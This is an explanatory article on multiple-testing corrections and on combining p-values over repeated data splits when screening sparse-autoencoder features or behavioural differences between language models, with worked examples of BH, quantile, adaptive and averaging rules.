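# Combining p-values over repeated sample splits when screening many model behaviours or features

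## Why screening on held-out data can give a different answer each time

In statistics, screening means testing many candidates on one dataset to find the few that deserve further study. Geneticists screen hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for links with a disease, and researchers now screen the behaviours and internal components of language models in a similar way. In both fields, some of the thousands of candidates will look promising by chance alone.

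A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network trained to express those activations as a combination of a few active elements from a dictionary of thousands. Each element is called an SAE feature, and many have a readable meaning, such as a particular word or a grammatical pattern. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. With this material, a researcher can test whether each feature's activity differs between positive and negative sentences. We call this the sentiment screen. Its candidates are the features, its family is all 32,768 of them, and an item is one sentence with its activations.

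The set-up is different for behaviours. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a model with an altered version of itself, such as one in which they had edited ten facts. They sorted their prompts into 200 groups (135, 50 and 15 from three prompt collections). For each group, a language model received about twenty pairs of answers and wrote a short description of how the two models differed. A second language model then scored held-out answers against that description, without being told which model had produced them. The candidates here are the 200 descriptions, and an item is a prompt with a response.

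### P-values and e-values

Every test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that a given candidate has no effect or is absent. In the sentiment screen, the null hypothesis is that a feature's activity has no association with the label. Rejecting it establishes only an association. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe a model completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the feature with the highest association score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

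A p-value is a number computed from the data, and small values count as evidence against the null hypothesis. It is valid if, when the null is true, the probability that it is at most u is no more than u, for any level u. A valid p-value is therefore 0.05 or less at most one time in twenty when the null is true. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, also describe a newer measure, the e-value, which is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. Large e-values count as evidence against the null. An e-value can be read as the payout on a one-dollar bet that returns at most a dollar on average under the null, so a payout of 20 would be unlikely if the null were true.

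Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to eight prompts and picks the altered model's answer as more evasive seven times. Under the null hypothesis, each pick is a fair coin toss, so the p-value is the chance of seven or more such picks out of eight, which is 9/256, or 0.035. For an e-value, one can divide the probability of these picks under an alternative fixed in advance, such as a 75% rate, by their probability under a fair coin. This gives 0.75⁷ × 0.25 × 2⁸, or about 8.5. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, here 0.12, so the e-value is much weaker evidence in this case. But the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. P-values lack this property, which is a problem when someone has several p-values for the same candidate.

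### Counting errors over a family

If no candidate had a real effect, a threshold of 0.05 would yield ten false discoveries on average in a family of 200 candidates, and about 1,640 in the sentiment screen. The analysis therefore has to correct for the size of the family, and the form of the correction depends on which error one wants to limit.

The stricter choice is to control the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false discovery among all m candidates. The Bonferroni procedure keeps the FWER at or below a level α, under any dependence between the p-values, by rejecting only null hypotheses with p-values of at most α/m. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00025 for 200 candidates and about 0.0000015 for 32,768.

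Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a milder target. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, counted as zero when there are none. It equals the FWER if every null hypothesis is true and is smaller otherwise. Their procedure, BH for short, limits it to a chosen level q as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
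2. Find the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q/m.
3. Reject the null hypotheses with the i smallest p-values.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) follows the same steps with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Five p-values are enough to see the procedures at work, with q and α both at 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | BY threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
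| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0044 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.0088 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.0131 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.0175 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.0219 | 0.010 |

BH gives four discoveries. The third p-value misses its own threshold, but BH still counts it because the fourth meets its threshold. BY and Bonferroni give one discovery each. Under BH, a small change in one candidate's p-value can change whether another candidate is selected. If the fourth p-value rises from 0.038 to 0.041, BH gives only two discoveries, and the third candidate is no longer selected even though its own p-value has not changed.

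BH's guarantee holds when the p-values are independent and under some forms of dependence. BY's guarantee holds under any dependence, but BY is stricter because it divides BH's thresholds by about 5.9 for 200 candidates and about 11 for 32,768. Researchers mostly use BH. Pope and colleagues applied it within each prompt collection, and *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for signs of virulence in the SAE features of protein models, applied it to tests of all 12,288 features at once.

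### Choosing and testing on the same items

All these corrections assume that m counts every candidate the researcher has looked at. That assumption fails when someone uses the data to pick the best candidates and then tests only those on the same data, as if they had been chosen in advance. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the simplest case. They drew one noisy measurement for each of many candidates, took the candidate with the largest measurement, and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. With no real differences between the candidates, the interval contained the true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. With a strong signal the figure was 88.8%, because the selected candidate then nearly always had the largest true value. The problem is therefore worst when signals are weak, which is when a researcher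 most needs the test.

Some ways of choosing candidates avoid this problem. Enkhbayar cut the 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activity before testing anything. That step did not use the sentiment labels, so it could not favour features that happened to match them. Testing all the features and correcting for all of them, as in *VFUSE*, also avoids the problem, but it requires the largest correction and a complete list of candidates. The model comparison has no such list, because its candidates are proposed only after a person or a model has read the answers.

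Splitting the data deals with both difficulties. Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Inference*, set out the single-split procedure in four steps, which carry over to a screen of model features or behaviours:

1. Divide the items at random into a selection half and a test half.
2. Choose the candidates using the selection half only.
3. Compute a p-value for each chosen candidate on the test half, and assign every other candidate a p-value of 1.
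4. Multiply each p-value by the number of chosen candidates, with a ceiling of 1, and report those at or below α.

The last step corrects only for the candidates that reached the test half. If 100 of 32,768 features reach it, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, over 300 times as high as the threshold for testing all of them. A researcher who prefers to limit the FDR can apply BH to the chosen candidates instead.

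Sample splitting relies on the items being independent. If they are, the selection half carries no information about the noise in the test half, so once the choice is fixed, the test statistic has the same distribution as if the researcher had named the candidate before seeing any data. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this holds however informally the researcher chose the candidate, even by browsing through examples. It does not hold if related items, such as prompts built from one template, end up in both halves.

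The statistician David Cox analysed data splitting in 1975, using an idealised problem that Vovk (2020) revisits in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. One of several groups of measurements has a mean above zero. The analyst uses part of the data to pick the group with the largest mean and tests that group on the rest. With ten groups, a fairly strong signal, a 1% significance level and 40% of the data used for choosing, the analyst picks the right group and gets a significant result 64% of the time. With a test that uses all the data and corrects for the choice, the figure is 82%. Vovk puts the efficiency that Cox found at about 80%, so being free to explore the data first reduces efficiency only modestly.

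Wasserman and Roeder (2009), in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, built a full procedure on the idea for regression with more variables than observations. They split the data into three equal parts: one to fit a series of models, one to choose among them, and one to test the variables in the chosen model. They also tried a version that used the same part for choosing and testing, and called the critical value it needed "hopelessly large". The two-part procedure above avoids this problem because it does all the choosing, including tuning the selection method, on the selection half. Regression also requires the selection step to keep every variable that matters. Otherwise, the remaining variables act as proxies for the missing one and the tests are invalid. A screen that tests candidates one at a time does not need this condition, because whether a feature is associated with the label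 does not depend on which other features reached the test half.

### The p-value lottery

Cox also noted that because the split is random, "different investigators analyzing the same data" by the same method can get different answers. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008) named this the "p-value lottery" in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*. A single split gives one random draw from the many p-values that the same data could have produced.

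Their example comes from genetics. They had measured how strongly a certain protein binds to each of 287 segments of DNA, and had scored how well each of 195 candidate motifs (short DNA words) matched each segment. They wanted to know which motifs predict binding. With a single split they found none at the 5% level. When they repeated the split many times and combined the p-values, they found one. The true answer isn't known, so the example can't prove that the motif is a real binding site. It does show that the result of a single split depended on how the data happened to be divided. Their rule for combining splits can give a discovery only if at least about one split in twenty yields a corrected p-value well below 0.05, so with some random seeds they would have found the same motif from a single split.

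A rough calculation for the sentiment screen shows how much a p-value can vary between random splits of the same data. If a feature's test statistic on all 4,096 sentences is z = 5 (five standard errors from zero) and the sentences are treated as independent, then its statistic on a test half of 2,048 sentences averages 5/√2, or about 3.5, across splits, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In 95% of splits the statistic lies between 2.1 and 4.9, so the p-value ranges from 0.03 down to about one in a million.

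Selection makes the problem worse. The statistics on the two halves always add up to about 7.1, so a split that leaves strong evidence in the test half leaves weak evidence in the selection half. Suppose the researcher keeps the 100 strongest features. If nearly all the others are noise, a feature needs a z of about 3 on the selection half to be kept, and then about 3.5 on the test half to pass Bonferroni. Our feature meets both thresholds in roughly 32% of splits. Two analysts using different random seeds would disagree about it roughly 44% of the time.

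On the undivided data, the same feature has a p-value of about 0.0000006 and passes Bonferroni over all 32,768 features, whatever the seed. So when the list of candidates exists before anyone looks at the labels, splitting the data can reduce both power and reproducibility, and a researcher should have a reason for doing it. Testing on the undivided data is not an option for the model comparison.

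Experiments confirm the arithmetic. Vovk generated ten datasets for each of several versions of Cox's problem and split every dataset 100 times. With a strong signal and two groups, most p-values were below 1% whichever split he used, but with moderate signals the result depended heavily on the split. Dezeure and colleagues show the p-values of a single gene over 50 splits of a dataset on riboflavin production in bacteria, and describe such results as "wildly different". *Finite Sample Hypothesis Tests for Stacked Estimating Equations* (2019) reports that they demonstrated p-values ranging from 0 to 1 on one dataset.

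Language-model audits show a similar-looking pattern. Pope and colleagues ran their whole pipeline three times for each alteration. For a large alteration, retraining a model on another model's reasoning, an average of 108 of the 135 candidates in the biggest prompt collection passed, with a standard deviation of 2.5 between runs. For the model with ten edited facts, the average was 41 and the standard deviation 12. The random split is probably not the only cause, since independent runs can also differ in the sampled answers and in the descriptions themselves. Still, this pattern is expected if many candidates are near the threshold. Summary figures can hide this variation. In the edited model, the average score for how well the validated descriptions distinguished the two models varied by only 0.007 between runs, while the number of validated descriptions varied by 12.

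If an analyst fixes the seed and publishes it, others can reproduce the computation exactly, but the seed is still arbitrary, and readers can't know how many other seeds the analyst tried. An analyst who reruns the split until the list looks right is using the test half to make the selection, so the guarantee of a single split no longer holds.

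## Deciding what counts as one candidate

Combining p-values over many splits only makes sense if they all come from tests of the same null hypothesis. The researcher therefore has to define each null hypothesis before repeating the split, and independently of which items landed in the selection half. This is easy for SAE features but much harder for behaviours that a language model describes in words.

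A null hypothesis such as "Feature 5,030 is unrelated to sentiment" becomes testable once the researcher decides how to measure the feature on a sentence (whether it is active at all, or how strongly on average), how to compare positive and negative sentences, and what population the sentences come from. If any of these choices changes between splits, the p-values belong to different candidates.

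### Features with a fixed index

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) applies SAEs to open-ended survey answers. Carlson runs each answer through a language model with an SAE that someone else trained on other text, and records which of about 10,000 features are active anywhere in the answer. Each feature is tested against one null hypothesis, for example that it appears equally often in the treatment and control groups. Only then does a language model describe the features that passed. Feature 5,030 is the same candidate however the data are split, and its description can't influence the test.

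This works only if the dictionary stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a new SAE on each collection of texts. If a researcher trained a new SAE for every split, feature 17 in one split would be unrelated to feature 17 in the next. The safe course is to train the SAE once, on separate texts, and freeze it.

A feature and its description are also two different candidates. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart they can be. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the absolute difference in its average between texts with and without the feature, and let S′ be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description. Then

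|S′ − S| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(feature absent), P(description does not fit)),

where precision and recall measure how well the description and the feature's activity coincide. Suppose S is 0.20 and both the feature and the described property are absent from 90% of texts. With precision and recall of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.11, so S′ is at least 0.09. With 0.8 it is 0.22, and the description might have no association with the outcome at all. A significant feature therefore doesn't make its description significant.

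Movva and colleagues therefore test the descriptions. Their method, HypotheSAEs, selects 20 features that predict the outcome and has a language model describe each one. Another model then marks which held-out texts fit each description. Across three datasets, 45 of 60 descriptions were significant after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three competing methods. But they put all 20 descriptions into one regression, so each null hypothesis is that a description has no association with the outcome when the other 19 are held fixed. If another split produced a different list, the null hypothesis would change even for a description with the same wording. To combine splits, researchers should either test each description separately or fix the variables to adjust for in advance. The method in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified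 Covariates* (2026), which extends HypotheSAEs, has researchers name such variables for the selection step.

### Behaviours described in words

Without a dictionary, a person or a model has to read the texts and write the descriptions. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had a version of GPT-3 propose differences between two collections of text, then ranked the proposals by how often they held in a larger sample.

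A year later, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added a test on held-out data. Its system, D5, collected 60 proposals at a time from one half of the data and kept those with a p-value below 0.001 on that same half. This p-value is only a filter, because the proposing model had already read some of the texts. Across 675 problems, D5 produced 3,296 descriptions. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers picked 21 descriptions by hand, partly because these looked likely to reach a small p-value, and tested them on the other half. Thirteen passed BH at 10%. The FDR guarantee covers only those 21 tests.

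The model comparison by Pope and colleagues is a good example of current practice. They generate and test one description for each group of prompts. Within each group, they split the data by prompt, which keeps all responses to a prompt on the same side. This matters because even in the smallest collection they sampled 20 to 100 responses per question. A second language model, the discriminator, rates from 0 to 100 how well a held-out response fits the original model. For real alterations, they collect 120 to 400 ratings per description. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the ratings, then gives the p-value for BH at a level of 0.05.

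The test uses the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the altered model. The AUC is 0.5 if the description is useless. With 200 ratings, its standard error under the null hypothesis is about 0.04, so a single discovery among 135 candidates needs an AUC of about 0.64.

The null hypothesis is that this description doesn't help this discriminator tell the two models apart on this group of prompts. Rejecting it doesn't mean that every clause of the description is true. For example, one validated description attributes narrative asides, contradictory claims and occasional endorsement of problematic statements to one model, and step-by-step reasoning and explicit ethical limits to the other. Any one of these traits could account for all of the discriminator's improvement.

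Pope and colleagues tested the method on known differences. They told a model to answer as someone with one of 36 traits, such as a belief in Hinduism or an interest in acquiring power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction on prompts about the other 35 traits. On average 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and in every run at least one of them named the planted trait. But on average only 65% of the prompt groups led to a description that named it, so about a dozen of the 35 descriptions passed without doing so, typically because they captured something related but less specific. The method is very good at detecting that two models differ, but less good at describing the difference accurately.

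For real alterations, the standard deviations of 2.5 and 12 mentioned earlier describe the spread of the counts over three complete runs, not the uncertainty of their averages. They were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs rather than by one less. We can tell from another result, which has an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Its counts must have been 0, 0 and 2, which give 0.9 only with that formula. The usual estimates would be about 22% larger, or roughly 3 and 15, and even those are very uncertain with three runs.

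We also can't tell from these figures whether the three runs found the same behaviours. Each run generated its own descriptions, so the runs did not all test the same 135 candidates. Pope and colleagues call their method highly reproducible because differences between runs explain only 0.02% of the variance in AUC. But that percentage concerns averages over many descriptions, and two runs could each validate 41 descriptions with none in common.

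The results also depend on the discriminator. Rerunning the pipeline for the edited model with two other discriminators reduced the average number of validated descriptions per prompt collection from 29.3 to 14.0 and 16.7. An analyst combining splits should therefore use the same discriminator and instructions in all of them.

### Three designs for a changing list

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives a small example of why such lists change. Two of four people would talk about a political candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not. The other two would talk about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. The analyst reads only about morals and immigration if the first two are treated, and only about polarisation and taxes if the other two are. The categories that seem natural therefore depend on the random assignment. Random splits have the same effect,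 since a language model that reads different responses will write different descriptions.

The simplest solution is to propose candidates only once. The researcher reserves part of the data for proposals, freezes the list together with the scoring method, and uses the rest only for testing. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* suggests reserving half by default and using the test half only once. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, add that researchers should publicly archive the proposals before anyone opens the test data. Each description then keeps the same number throughout, as an SAE feature does. Splitting the remaining data repeatedly helps only if the list is too long to test in full and needs another round of selection. The results still depend partly on chance, because a different reserved portion would have produced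 a different list.

The second design repeats the proposal step in each split. A matching rule assigns each new description to a candidate, and the test half gives that candidate's p-value. Candidates not proposed in that split get a p-value of 1, which is always valid because it never counts as evidence. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann use the same convention in their regression method, so different splits may select different candidates. Every item can contribute to proposals in some splits and to tests in others, but the results depend heavily on the matching rule.

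There are several ways to build a matching rule. Zhong and colleagues asked a language model whether two D5 descriptions were equivalent, similar or irrelevant to each other. Movva and colleagues also compared descriptions by marking which texts fit each one, then paired those whose marks were most strongly correlated. Pope and colleagues grouped descriptions by the correlation between the discriminator's ratings. Because they wanted to shorten the final report, they included only descriptions that had passed the test, and they favoured those with a high AUC when choosing one to represent each group. A matching rule must not use test results in this way. It could instead use correlations computed on reserved texts for all descriptions, whether or not they passed.

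If an analyst clusters the descriptions from all splits, the clusters can depend on a split's test data even if the analyst never looks at a p-value. This is because the descriptions from the other splits come from a model that has read many of that split's test items. It is safer to fix a catalogue of behaviours beforehand and compare each new description only with the catalogue. If two descriptions in one split match the same entry, the analyst can keep whichever came first, or test both and double the smaller p-value.

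The proposing model must not carry anything over between splits either. By default, the pipeline of Pope and colleagues periodically tells the model to avoid themes that earlier descriptions have covered, and the timing depends on how many of those descriptions have passed a provisional test. If these instructions carried over to the next split, results from one test half would influence the next proposals, which the analyst would then test on many of the same items.

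Wrong matches can produce false claims. Suppose the rule keeps assigning "gives shorter answers" to the entry "is more evasive", and the altered model does give shorter answers. The small combined p-value will then look like evidence that the model is more evasive. But a small combined p-value is only evidence that at least one of the matched descriptions is right. People find such judgments hard too. When Pope and colleagues had two people decide whether 60 descriptions named the planted trait, the two agreed on 77% of the descriptions. The language model used as a judge agreed with one person 83% of the time and with the other 77%.

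Some pairs of descriptions are easy to judge, such as two from D5 about rude airline staff, one adding that they were unprofessional and the other that they were unhelpful. Other pairs are harder. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compares the responses of chat models, lists a polite offer of further help and a request for more context as separate differences, but a lenient rule might merge them. When in doubt, it is better to keep descriptions separate, although this reduces power. A candidate that appears in only 40% of the lists has a p-value of 1 in the other 60%, so its median p-value is 1 however strong the evidence is when it does appear.

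Matching is unnecessary if a weaker claim is enough. The prompt groups of Pope and colleagues can stay the same in every split, so each group can be a candidate. The null hypothesis is then that both models have the same distribution of responses to the group's prompts. If that is true, no description can separate the models, so every split gives a valid p-value for the same null hypothesis, however the description is worded. Rejecting it shows that the models respond differently to these prompts, but the descriptions only suggest how.

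Modarressi and colleagues likewise ask whether two groups of texts differ at all before they ask how. *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference* (2025) tests a null hypothesis of this kind on two halves of the data. A language model computes how probable each text in one half is, given examples of either group from the other half as context. The halves then swap roles, and the method averages the two test statistics. Because there is only one null hypothesis, there are no candidates to match.

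The third design pools the proposals from all splits and tests them on new data. The analyst can merge duplicates freely, even after looking at the old results, because those results did not use the new data. The family is the merged list, which may be long because twenty splits with 200 descriptions each give 4,000 before merging. The main drawback is having to collect new prompts and responses. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) automates much of this work with an agent that states hypotheses about a model's behaviour, generates queries to test them and uses e-values to control errors.

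### Why the old splits cannot test a pooled list

Pooling the proposals and then testing every one of them on the test halves of the original splits would take fewer resources, but it isn't valid because almost all of the data was used to write the list. With ten random splits into equal halves, an item has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being in a selection half. In the sentiment screen, that would leave about four of the 4,096 sentences unused.

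The resulting bias is large. When there are thousands of candidates, one with no real effect will occasionally get onto the list by reaching z = 3.5 on the selection half of split 1. The test half of split 1 shares no items with that selection half, so the chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05 there is the correct 5%. But about half the items in the test half of split 2 were in the selection half of split 1. On that test half, the candidate's z averages 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.87, which raises the chance to about 55%. Adding more splits doesn't help, because most of them also test the candidate on items that got it selected.

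The second design avoids this problem because a split can provide evidence for a candidate only if the candidate was proposed from that split's own selection half. We can't correct for every possible description in words, as we can for every SAE feature.

### Association and causation

A null hypothesis about association and one about causation are different candidates, even when they concern the same feature. The work by Guo and colleagues, with its example about the language of Turkey, shows how far apart the two can be. They used 7,063 prompts to select features in four models and another 1,755 to measure what happens when one changes those features. Their main quantity is the first-order effect of an intervention,

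α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where H is the model's activations, Δ(H) is the change made to them, and ∇F(H) is the sensitivity of the output (here the log-probability of the answer) to small changes. For each prompt one multiplies the change by the sensitivity, and then averages over prompts.

Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, data on activations and outputs alone can't determine how changing an activation affects the output. Ordinary prompts produce only some combinations of activations, and an intervention usually creates others. In their simplest example, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first activation predicts that raising it by one unit raises the output by one unit, but changing the first activation alone doesn't change the output.

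In their experiments, the first-order effect of pushing the activations along a selected feature's direction was typically only 3% to 5% of the effect a regression implied. When they switched off single features, predictions based on the model's sensitivity got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression appears to do worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It used activations only at the last position in the text, so it predicted zero effect for features that were active only earlier.

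In the sentiment screen, a feature's activity can be related to the label even if switching the feature off changes nothing. To test the null hypothesis that switching it off changes nothing, a researcher needs to switch features off on the test half and compute p-values from the results. Repeating the splits can't provide this evidence, though it can make the association more convincing.

The model comparison gives better grounds for a causal claim, because both models answer the same prompts and the alteration itself is an intervention. Modarressi and colleagues note that differences between groups of texts have a causal interpretation only if the groups come from a randomised experiment. But the comparison shows only the effect of the alteration as a whole. Pope and colleagues found that their edited model kept drifting towards topics such as Albania and the USSR. They suspect spillover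 from the edits, one of which changed an answer to Tirana, the Albanian capital. That is plausible, but testing it would require another candidate, defined by comparing the edited model with one that has only the other nine edits.

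## Combining one candidate's p-values over many splits

Once a candidate has a fixed definition, an analyst can split the data many times and collect one p-value for it from each split. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann proposed a way of doing this in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*. Their multi-split procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the items at random into two halves, independently of all earlier splits.
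2. Run the single-split procedure on them, and record each candidate's p-value after multiplication by the number of candidates chosen in that split (or 1 if the candidate wasn't chosen).
3. Repeat the first two steps until there have been B splits.
4. Combine each candidate's B p-values by a rule fixed in advance.

Their simulations used 50 splits. For a single candidate named in advance, the multiplication in step 2 is unnecessary and everything depends on the rule in step 4.

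The rule has to handle p-values that depend on one another. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, point out that the p-values are independent draws once the data are fixed, because each split is a fresh random division. But all the splits use the same data, so a useless candidate that looks good by chance in the data as a whole will look good in most of the splits. *Multiple-Splitting Projection Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2021) proves that such p-values are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Exchangeability doesn't determine how strongly they depend on one another, which varies with the test and the selection method, so the standard rules allow for any dependence.

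### The quantile rule

The simplest rule starts from a fraction γ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. The combined p-value is

Q(γ) = min{1, γ-quantile of P/γ},

where P stands for the candidate's p-values over the B splits. In practice, one sorts the p-values, takes the one at position γB (rounded up) and divides it by γ. With γ = 0.5, this gives twice the median.

Q(γ) is a valid p-value, meaning that an analyst who rejects when Q(γ) is at most α will reject a true null hypothesis with probability at most α. Q(γ) is at most α exactly when at least a fraction γ of the splits have a p-value of at most αγ. Under the null hypothesis, each split has such a p-value with probability at most αγ, so the expected share of such splits is also at most αγ. This holds even if the splits are dependent, because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values. By Markov's inequality,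 a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level c with probability at most μ/c. The share of splits with a p-value of at most αγ therefore reaches γ with probability at most αγ/γ, which is α.

An analyst who uses twice the median p-value at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when at least half of the splits have a p-value of 0.025 or less. If the null hypothesis is true, the share of splits with such a p-value averages at most 2.5% over all the datasets that might have arisen. That share can therefore reach half in at most 5% of datasets, because a higher percentage would raise the average above 2.5%.

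### Searching over quantiles

The best γ is hard to know in advance. A candidate with moderate evidence in nearly every split does well with a large γ, and one with strong evidence in a few splits does well with a small γ. Computing Q(γ) for many values of γ and reporting the smallest Q(γ) isn't valid, because every additional γ gives a useless candidate another chance to pass. With ten splits and a search over all ten positions, a test at a nominal 5% can have a false-positive rate of almost 15% under the least favourable dependence.

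Under the adaptive rule, the analyst sets a lower limit γ_min, finds the smallest Q(γ) for γ between γ_min and 1, and multiplies it by 1 − log γ_min (natural logarithm) to correct for the search. Meinshausen and colleagues, who proposed the rule, recommend a limit of 0.05, which gives a factor of 3.996. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would raise the factor to 5.6.

To see where the factor comes from, give each split a score: the largest value of 1/γ, among the permitted values of γ, for which the split's p-value p is at most αγ. The score is then

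- 0 if p is above α,
- α/p if p is between αγ_min and α,
- 1/γ_min if p is below αγ_min.

If Q(γ) is at most α for any permitted γ, then at least a fraction γ of the splits score 1/γ or more, so the average score is at least 1. Under the null hypothesis, p-values below αγ_min contribute αγ_min × 1/γ_min = α to the expected score. Those between αγ_min and α contribute the integral of α/x over that range, which is −α log γ_min. The expected score is therefore at most α(1 − log γ_min), and by Markov's inequality, so is the probability that the average score reaches 1. Multiplying the combined p-value by 1 − log γ_min brings this bound back to α.

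Hommel's older rule searches every position from the smallest p-value upwards and multiplies the result by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B. This factor is 2.93 for ten splits. For up to 30 splits it stays below 3.996, the adaptive rule's factor at its usual limit of 0.05, so Hommel's rule never gives a larger p-value than the adaptive rule with that limit.

Researchers often use few splits when each one takes a lot of computation. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, test whether a group of inputs, such as a region of an image, helps a neural network to predict an outcome. Each split requires training one network with those inputs and another without them, so they usually use only 3 to 10 splits. To combine the p-values, they offer a choice between Hommel's rule and a quantile fixed in advance. Repeating the model comparison also takes a lot of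 computation.

### Averages of p-values

The arithmetic mean of several valid p-values isn't a valid p-value, but Rüschendorf proved in 1982 that twice the mean is valid under any dependence. Meng later rediscovered this result. Mattner found that the geometric mean becomes valid when multiplied by e (about 2.718). *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2018) extends these results to a family of averages and computes the exact factor for the geometric mean, which is slightly smaller than e but practically equal to it for five or more p-values.

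These proofs also use scores. A split with a p-value p below α scores 2 − 2p/α for the arithmetic mean and log(α/p) for the geometric mean. All other splits score 0. Under the null hypothesis, both scores have an expected value of at most α. If twice the arithmetic mean is at most α, then 2 − 2p/α averages at least 1 over the splits. The score is never lower than 2 − 2p/α, so it also averages at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the average score is at least 1 with probability at most α. The same argument works for the geometric mean.

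Dividing any of these scores by α gives an e-value, so each rule amounts to averaging e-values. Ramdas and Wang prove that, under arbitrary dependence, every rule that scales in proportion to the p-values and can't be improved upon has this form.

They also show why the factor 2 can't be lowered. Let U be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then U and 1 − U are both valid p-values, and their average is always 0.5. With a factor of 1.8, the combined p-value would always be 0.9, but a valid p-value can be 0.9 or less at most 90% of the time.

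The same problem can arise at 0.05 as at 0.9. Suppose that in 5% of datasets the p-values from different splits are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and in the other 95% they are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. A single split then gives a valid p-value. With many splits, the mean and the median are both about 0.025 in the first 5% of datasets, and the geometric mean is about 0.05/e. The factors 2, 2 and e bring all three to 0.05, which a valid p-value can reach in 5% of datasets. Any smaller factor would give a combined p-value below 0.05 in those same datasets, which is too often. Vovk and Wang prove that a factor too small to be valid in general is also invalid at every level, so an analyst who only tests at 5% still needs the full factor.

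Exchangeability doesn't allow a smaller factor either, unless the rule depends on the order of the splits. Randomly shuffling any set of p-values makes them exchangeable without changing their mean or median, so a factor that is large enough for exchangeable p-values is large enough for all p-values.

### An example with ten p-values

Suppose that ten splits give these p-values for one candidate, in ascending order: 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.002, 0.003, 0.006, 0.010, 0.021, 0.040, 0.110 and 0.350.

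With γ = 0.5, the median is the fifth-smallest p-value, so doubling it gives 2 × 0.006 = 0.012. Software that averages the two middle values would give 0.016, which is also valid because it is larger. For the adaptive rule, dividing each p-value by its position as a fraction of ten gives 0.0040, 0.0045, 0.0067, 0.0075, 0.012 and then larger numbers. Multiplying the smallest, 0.0040, by 3.996 gives 0.016. Using Hommel's factor of 2.93 instead gives 0.012. The geometric mean is 0.0092, or 0.025 after multiplying by e. The arithmetic mean is 0.054, or 0.109 after doubling.

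At the 5% level, the candidate would pass under every rule except twice the mean. The table shows how these results change if the largest p-value rises to 1, as it would if the candidate had not been selected in that split, or if the smallest is divided by 100.

| Rule | Original p-values | 0.350 becomes 1 | 0.0004 becomes 0.000004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the median | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |
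| e × geometric mean | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| Twice the mean | 0.109 | 0.239 | 0.109 |
| e × geometric mean, truncated | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Twice the mean, truncated | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the worst splits, and here the two largest p-values make up 85% of the total. This makes the rule a poor fit for the multi-split procedure, which gives a candidate a p-value of 1 in any split where it isn't selected. A candidate that goes unselected in just 3 of 100 splits has a mean of at least 0.03, so its combined p-value is at least 0.06.

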